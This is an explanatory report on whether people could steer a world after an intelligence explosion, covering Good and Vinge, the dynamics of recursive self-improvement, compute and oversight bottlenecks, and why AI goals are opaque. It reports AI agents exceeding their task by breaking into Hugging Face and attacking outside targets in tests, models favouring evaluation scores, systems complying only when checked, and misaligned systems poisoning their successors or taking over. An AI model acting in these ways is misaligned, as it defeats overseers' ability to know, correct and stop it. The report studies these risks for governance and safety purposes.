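# Who would steer the world after an intelligence explosion? Human control, unknown goals, and the difference between being dominated and being a passenger

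## What would it mean for people to steer a world that contains a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, but researchers, company executives and politicians argue about it as something that could arrive within years or decades. Much of the argument is about who would direct events afterwards: people in general, the few people who command the system, or the system itself.

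The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" in a petition against building it, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This is a high bar, and a program that beats every mathematician but cannot run a company would not meet it. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told CBS that a massive cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together would certainly count.

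Recent US government usage has made the word ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal communications. The new term keeps the old legal definition for now, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) explains, so a federal web page about "SI" may be about an ordinary chatbot. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* includes an objection from Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics, who thinks the label exaggerates what current systems can do. The question of control concerns superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

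An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what people intend or value. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. A system can be aligned without being under human control, since it might do what people want even if nobody could stop it. Control can also limit the harm from poor alignment, because a badly aligned system might stay harmless as long as somebody can switch it off.

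Even specialists use "loss of control" loosely. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. When another commentator wondered what people mean by such words, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some use them as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small delegations, without a seizure of power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time* and lists several moments separately, including the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, and a visible takeover, with the AIs clearly in charge. If these are different moments, people could lose the ability to change course while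 daily life still looked normal.

### The condition in Good's argument

In 1951, Alan Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He said people might be able to keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected the species to feel humbled even so.

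Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a lecture at IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he said the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

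His better-known paper, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, helped make its central passage famous by quoting it in Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the passage as Vinge quotes it, Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

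Whether people could steer depends on Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to control it. If they cannot check its answer, they are relying on the same docility that the answer was meant to secure. One docile machine would also not be enough, because it would have successors. Good expected his own theory to explain the first machine's behaviour only in part. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His remedy had also changed since 1959, from giving machines the aim of serving people, which researchers now call alignment, to docility, which is closer to control.

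Vinge expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that people could no more use a superhumanly intelligent machine as their tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs. The analogy is incomplete because rabbits did not build humans or train them to be useful to rabbits. Vinge partly concedes this when he calls people "the initiators" and says they are free to set initial conditions that make the result less hostile, though he adds that the right nudge may be unclear, as it is when starting an avalanche.

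### Four abilities

Steering is ongoing, whereas setting initial conditions is a choice made once. To steer, people must be able to know what is being done and why, choose among alternatives, have their choice carried out, and reverse it. These four abilities are this report's own working standard for comparing outcomes, and are not taken from Good, Vinge, or any agreed definition in the field.

A parliament and its central bank are a familiar test case. Parliament sets a goal by law, usually stable prices, and leaves interest rates to the bank. Few members could do the bank's job, but they can get the knowledge they need by summoning the governor and demanding reasons. They can also hear rival economists and choose a different goal. Officials and courts will apply the new law, and if it works badly, parliament can amend it again or arrange for someone else to run the bank. Reversal here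 means only that parliament can withdraw its instruction or the authority it gave the bank, since nobody can undo last year's recession.

So people can steer without doing the work themselves or matching the expertise of whoever does it. If steering required equal expertise, people could not steer a world that contains a superintelligence, because a superintelligence by definition has more expertise than they do.

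Any one of the four can fail while the others hold. Suppose the bank gave its reasons in a million pages that no outside economist could follow. Parliament would still vote and the bank would still obey, but the members wouldn't understand what they were voting on. If the bank also drafted every option they saw, it would in effect be making the choice for them. If instead the staff ignored a new mandate, parliament would be well informed but powerless. And if every payment in the country ran through software that only the present staff could operate, parliament might understand the problem, pick a remedy and find the staff willing to go, but dismissing them would do more harm than the country could bear.

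Delegating to a central bank also depends on conditions that aren't written into any statute. Central bankers think at about the same speed as legislators, outside economists of similar skill can check their forecasts, and a governor who defies the law faces courts and police. All of these conditions are in doubt when the delegate is a superintelligence, so although the central bank illustrates what steering is, it doesn't show that people could steer a superintelligence in the same way.

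### Four outcomes

Good wrote that the machine should tell "us" how to control it. He did not say who "us" was, which matters because a machine can be completely docile while obeying only five people. Including that possibility, the abilities could end up distributed in four ways.

1. People steer. AI systems do much of the work of science, business and administration, while a broad public, acting through institutions that answer to it, keeps the four abilities over the main decisions. The relation resembles that of the parliament to its central bank, with a far wider gap in competence.
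2. A few people steer. The systems obey, but those they obey are a company's leadership, a government or some other small group. Everyone else has as much say as that group allows.
3. An AI dominates. One or more AI systems can interfere with people at will, whether or not they use the power. They may have gained it through a takeover, meaning a seizure of power against resistance or behind people's backs, or through delegations that no one can now withdraw.
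4. People are passengers. AI systems set the direction and people are carried along, perhaps in comfort, without a say in it. Vinge imagined something of the sort: "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods".

The current debate covers these outcomes unevenly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert views on advanced AI into three groups. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" assume that operators can keep a superintelligence under control, and they expect the first actor to have one to gain overwhelming power over all others, which is the second outcome on a world scale. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" deny that operators can keep control. They expect humanity to die out or permanently lose power, either in a sudden hostile takeover or as AI systems gradually replace people in every economic, political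 and social function. The "replacement doctrine" is a looser family of views on which AI does many human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order.

That last family fits the first outcome poorly, though it seems the natural match. Some of its members, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, foresee people taking part in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers. Such people might still vote on where things are going, or they might be passengers. The extinction doctrine doesn't separate a miserable subject population from a contented one, because "permanent disempowerment" could cover both. None of the three doctrines treats the comfortable passenger as a distinct case. Such a passenger might also be dominated, since a system that treats people well may keep the power to stop doing so.

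People in the industry recognise the separate dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned that if the companies succeeded in controlling their systems, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", according to CBS News. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence was arriving and wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In a handover, people choose or accept the transfer of the main decisions, so they become passengers without any takeover. Wang thinks a future with more human agency is possible, but only if the whole industry, including his own company, leaves its "default path".

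### Where AI stands in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no AI system meets the definition of a superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. But they have surpassed people in particular fields. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, very capable at hacking, and prone to putting good evaluation scores ahead of their designers' wishes. An Anthropic mathematician said in November that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified.

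Forecasts of when more capable AI will arrive differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the fast end with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On 10 November they estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that comprehensive human-level skill, a lower bar than superintelligence, will take years if not decades. People who are alarmed about AI do not always expect the earliest dates. Thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but accuses some forecasters of treating it as the baseline.

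Fast forecasters and sceptics rely on data from different companies. The fast forecasters were moved most by a November report from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI, which published richer data, found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam bases the sceptical case on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the tasks AI completes in real work there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released any of comparable detail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the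 companies differ or only their measurements do.

Past forecasts offer limited help. Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, and the period Vinge predicted runs until 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in geopolitical prediction, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to doubt confident predictions of slow progress, but 18 months of better models is thin evidence about the arrival of a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities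 are improving rapidly*, that progress is also becoming harder to measure.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes predictions of imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and an imminent transformation of the world, and notes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone who accepts the direction but doubts the speed would still face the problem of steering, because a superintelligence that arrived in 2060 would still be more capable than the people instructing it. A later date would give those people more time to test their controls and correct mistakes, but an intelligence explosion could take much of that time away.

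## Could an intelligence explosion outrun human oversight?

Overseeing AI research takes time because people have to read the results, debate what they mean and decide whether to build the next system. If AI systems take over the research, each new system could arrive sooner than the last, while people continue to review the work at the same speed as before. How far oversight falls behind depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

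Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) set out the case that the gap could become very large in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it shows that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now.

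### How AI research could feed on itself

The loop starts when a company has AI systems that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code or running experiments. The company can run many copies at once, so its effective research workforce grows without hiring. The larger workforce finds software improvements, such as more efficient ways to train and run models, better training data, or occasionally a new method. The company uses these to build a system that either does better research per copy or needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies. Either change increases the effective workforce again, and the company can put the new system to work on its successor almost immediately.

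Chan and colleagues focus on software because factories and data centres take years to build. Chip design also has a feedback loop, since better chips power better design tools, but people still do much of the work between generations. In AI research, the human share of the work could shrink to almost nothing, and each improvement would then speed up nearly the whole process.

According to the paper's supplement, OpenAI's computing power ("compute") alone could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, though the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. The estimate assumes AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than current models. Today's leading companies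 employ thousands of researchers. Twenty million would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines.

### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

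A simplified example shows why r = 1 is the dividing line. Let A be the level of the software and E the cumulative research effort, with A = E^r. Suppose new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A, because software that is twice as good supports twice as many AI researchers. To double A, the company must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. This ratio is 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.19 for r = 0.8. If we assume for illustration that the first doubling takes four months, the doubling times in months are as follows.

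| Doubling of the software level | r = 1.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Tenth | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| All ten together | 17.5 | 98.5 |

With r = 1.5, ten doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is about ten times faster than at the start. With r = 0.8, ten doublings take more than eight years, and progress slows throughout.

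Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the dividing line. But the 90% credible intervals, which the paper gives in a note, are much wider. They are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the loop could still fade for two of the three subfields.

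In the paper's own calculation, progress becomes ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This nearly matches the 17 months in the example, but partly by luck. In the supplement, λ measures how much faster a larger workforce makes progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. The example is the special case λ = 1. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the estimated time software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

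A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a friction. In the standard version of the model, as described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), λ is at most 1 because of duplicated work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the paper's values for r and the first doubling time moves the tenfold point from 17 months to about 23, so even an accurate measurement of r would not be enough to determine the speed of an explosion.

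Both calculations also start from a future day when AI can do all the research. They hold r constant, assume enough compute and data, and treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. Extended far enough, they give impossible results. In the example with r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that software would become infinitely good before the twentieth month. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress nears physical limits. The historical data may also overstate r, because they come from years when companies were buying far more compute, and some of the apparent software progress may be due to that extra compute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so r could be higher.

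### What could slow the loop down

r already accounts for diminishing returns, but not for shortages of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine whether researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can largely replace the other and below 1 if each is of little use without the other. Below 1, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for compute. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the software improves. But in that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

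"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other in AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If only the amount of compute matters, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models, the estimate is about zero, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments of that size.

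The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute on research as on training in every year, and they warn that the second estimate especially could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when experiments took 90% of its research and development compute and final training runs only 10%.

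Much depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and might get better at it with AI's help. But some inventions help mainly at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of training compute than when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues explain in an appendix that if most advances are like this, better algorithms would stop raising capabilities until the company could do the larger training runs needed to exploit them.

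Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly works this way, since an AI agent can change a training program and test whether the result improves. Biology relies more on slow, expensive real-world tests. The loop might therefore produce systems that are excellent at AI research but mediocre at biology. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread to other fields, for example if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

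Tasks that AI cannot do yet could also slow an intelligence explosion. If a project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project still takes a tenth of the original time, and speeding up those nine steps further will not help. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude generates code faster than people can review it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a formal model, in which better technology both makes AI research cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because cheap AI labour cannot replace the missing human work. If the share stops shrinking, the likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", which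 stalls when the work that AI does not help with holds back the rest. There is little evidence about which tasks AI will take longest to master.

The last friction is the wait for large training runs, which can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the models behind most forecasts leave out this "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop. He compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the noise grows in steps, one for each trip the sound makes through the air. If the microphone were 30 metres away, each step would last about a tenth of a second.

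Ord proves that progress can only reach infinity at a definite date if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He thinks this very unlikely. In the example with r = 1.5, the third doubling takes only two and a half months, less than a long training run. From then on, either each run must deliver more than one doubling or developers must improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Ord expects growth to climb from its human pace as AI shortens the loop, settle at a faster steady rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off. This should give overseers little comfort, because, as Ord says, even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

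*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, November 2026) gives more weight to the time spent waiting for test results. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, simulated agents making discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. More intelligent agents picked better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. Under these rules, one agent's advantage over another can never exceed the ratio of their intelligence scores. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish with slow physical tests, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in a digital field.

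The ceiling follows from the rules, but a real superintelligence might invent quicker tests or run thousands in parallel. Luuk also accepts that his argument is weakest in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. So the paper is better evidence against an overnight revolution in nanotechnology than against an explosion in AI software.

### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has published some of the most widely quoted figures on automation. Fortune (2026) reports that AI's share of the code merged at the company rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. A newer measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from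 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. In October 2025 Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The 26% figure is closer to what matters, but it is also Anthropic's own, and the company has acknowledged that its models did the rating. Despite these numbers, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says that the company has not built an AI that designs its successor entirely by itself, and that such an AI is not inevitable.

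Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself without extra staff or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their rough calibration, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's best Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff estimated that this made them roughly four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

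The margin is thinner than it looks because it depends on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. This is nearly the same quantity as r, except that they count compute as part of research effort and Chan and colleagues don't. If the return were between 1.2 and 1.9, the threshold would fall to between 13% and 8%, and the 9% gain per point would be close to it or past it. The better reason to think the loop is not yet self-sustaining is that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. A true gain of two would mean only about 4% per point. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the gain for the newest models.

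Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a staff productivity boost about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a boost of about 40-fold and estimates that about fivefold would be enough. METR later found that development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, which fits the lower number better unless productivity had jumped since the spring.

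Better data would narrow these disagreements but might not give a clear warning. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on how returns behave later. However strong a loop looks this year, it could still strengthen or stall. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that the public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

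### From speed to lost oversight

If the loop did reach ten times today's pace, a six-week safety review would span more than a year of progress at today's rate. By the time the reviewers decided whether to release a model, the company could be using a much more capable one for its research, which their decision wouldn't cover. Choosing among alternatives would therefore be the first of the four abilities to suffer. Ord points out that larger jumps between models also leave less chance to learn from the harm done by a moderately powerful system before a very powerful one arrives.

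Outside the laboratory, dangers and defences may not speed up equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. In computer security, by contrast, attackers and defenders could both work at machine speed.

As people drop out of the research, it becomes harder for them to know what is being done and why. The reviewers who slow Anthropic down are also part of its oversight. A company in a hurry will be tempted to review less or to let AI do the reviewing, and either change would show up as progress in every productivity figure. Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer do the research lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Losing that expertise also makes automation harder to reverse, since a company cannot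 take work back from its AI systems if nobody on staff can still do it. Even people who stayed closely involved might fall behind. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes this point about science in general, where AI could design experiments far faster than researchers can run them or absorb the results.

Having AI systems check other AI systems would restore the speed, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. If people cannot check the AI doing the checking, they know only what it reports. If the same system is also supposed to enforce their instructions, they can no longer count on their choices being carried out. AI agents already exceed their instructions at times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

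Flaws that pass from one generation of AI systems to the next pose the greatest risk to people's ability to reverse course. This could happen by accident. According to The Decoder, Anthropic worries that occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems. A badly aligned system could also deliberately tamper with the development of its successors, leaving them "poisoned", as Chan and colleagues put it.

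Small risks add up over successive generations of AI. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a serious, unnoticed flaw that all later generations inherit. The tenth generation would then have about a 40% chance of carrying at least one such flaw. At today's pace, ten generations would take years, and somebody might find the flaw in that time. At ten times the pace, they would have a tenth as long. Switching back to the previous model would not help if it had the same flaw, so people would need to know when the flaw arose and to have kept a version from before that point.

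Speed alone does not prove that people would lose control. A stock exchange matches orders far faster than anyone can follow, but it can still halt trading. A company could let AI systems run thousands of experiments a day and still require human approval before each large training run or release. Luuk's simulation suggests that such approval requirements slow the fastest agents most. In the digital setting, compulsory authorisation steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligent agent wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting for permission took up most of its schedule. AI could also speed up safety research, and society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in mathematics or coding long before it became superhuman in general.

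But the simulated agents could not ignore the gates or persuade anyone to let them through, and the simulated authorities had no competitors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. Whoever controls a gate must also judge whether the system is safe to let through. More time helps with that judgment only if there is some way to find out what the system's goals are.

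## Why is it hard to know what an advanced AI is aiming at?

An AI system has opaque goals if people cannot reliably infer its aims from its design, behaviour or internal workings. This opacity has three sources. First, developers do not write goals into modern AI systems, so any goals arise during training and developers have to discover them afterwards. Second, the same behaviour fits many different goals, so observing a system does not show which one it has. Third, a system may have no single stable goal.

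Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If the only problem were that nobody wrote the goals down, enough testing might reveal them. If different goals could produce the same behaviour, somebody has to look inside the system. If there is no stable goal, looking inside will reveal only pieces of one, and it would make more sense to ask how the system will behave in a particular situation than what it wants.

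### Goals that nobody wrote

Programmers can usually tell what a traditional program is for by reading its code. But a language model's code mostly describes how to train and run a network, and what the network has learned is stored in billions of numbers that no one chose individually. OpenAI's chief scientist calls AI "grown more than designed" (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times to slightly improve the network's results on its training task each time. Researchers can explain some small mechanisms in the finished system but not its behaviour as a whole, and neuroscientists are in a similar position with the brain.

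Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned system tries to do what people ask, which includes working out what they meant. A value-aligned system holds to general principles and applies them sensibly when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to cut costs. A goal-aligned AI will try to find savings, but if nobody thought to mention patients, its values determine whether it rejects a saving that would quietly endanger them. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry but considers value alignment more important in the long run.

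Developers have two main ways to train for alignment, and he finds a weakness in each. One is to reward good conduct while the model learns to achieve goals, usually by having another AI grade its actions against a written specification. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the graders cover and how the model generalizes to other situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

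The other way is to shape what the model absorbs from text, for instance by including documents that encourage good conduct. Later training on very hard objectives can weaken this influence. The model may keep producing thoughts that look well-meaning while directing them towards whatever achieves the objective. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

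In both cases, developers know what they rewarded but not what rule the model learned. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks being able to check the result is arguably even more important than the training techniques.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

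In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer picks a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The system then learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the reverse problem of working out the reward function from the policy. Even if the observer knows that the policy is optimal, many reward functions fit it. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most from worse ones, which is a sensible rule of thumb but not evidence that the agent has that reward function.

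Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes some of the rest. But real agents make mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this makes the problem much worse.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is.

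The natural reply is that such a planner is contrived and that the simplest explanation should win. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than π itself. But it takes only a few extra symbols to turn π into any of these:

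- The agent has no goals (R = 0) and simply follows π.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.
- The agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.

A realistic account of somebody's goals and biases is longer than all of these. Reversing both the goals and the way the person pursues them gives another account of about the same length that fits the same behavior. Suppose a planner p turns a reward R into a policy p(R), and let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R yields p(R), the same policy. For example, a chess player who always wins might be a brilliant player who wants to win, or a player who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose.

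Nobody believes the second story about the chess player because, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain, people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they tend to make. People did not get these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. The paper is about machines that learn human preferences, but its theorem holds for any observed agent. If that agent is an AI, the shared assumptions may not apply. Pachocki warns against relying on them because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence.

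The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's complete policy and so can already predict everything it will do. Someone overseeing an AI with that much knowledge of it would hardly need to know its goal. Real overseers know how a system behaves only in the situations they have tried, and they want to know its goal so that they can predict what it will do in others.

Suppose one AI system always follows instructions, and another follows them only when it expects to be checked. Both behave identically in a test where they expect a check, so a pass is no evidence of which system is being tested. An overseer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that she has the second system should still think so after it passes a thousand such tests.

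She learns something only if the system sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Say each test has a 1% chance of exposing the conditional system. After 300 clean, independent tests, her suspicion should fall to about 0.5%. If the system gets better at recognising tests and the chance drops to 0.01%, the same 300 clean results leave her suspicion at 9.7%, so the number of tests matters much less than how often the system mistakes them for real use.

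### There may be no single goal

Some researchers doubt that current systems have goals in any strong sense. On this view, a language model has a large collection of learned responses to different situations, and talk of what it "wants" is shorthand for patterns among them. Armstrong and Mindermann's first degenerate explanation, in which the reward is zero everywhere, formalises this idea. Behaviour alone can neither confirm nor refute this view.

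Current models behave inconsistently enough to make the view plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A small change of wording cut the rate by a factor of thirty. This doesn't look like the single-minded pursuit of a fixed hidden aim, but a system that aimed to score well within whatever rules it expected people to enforce could behave the same way.

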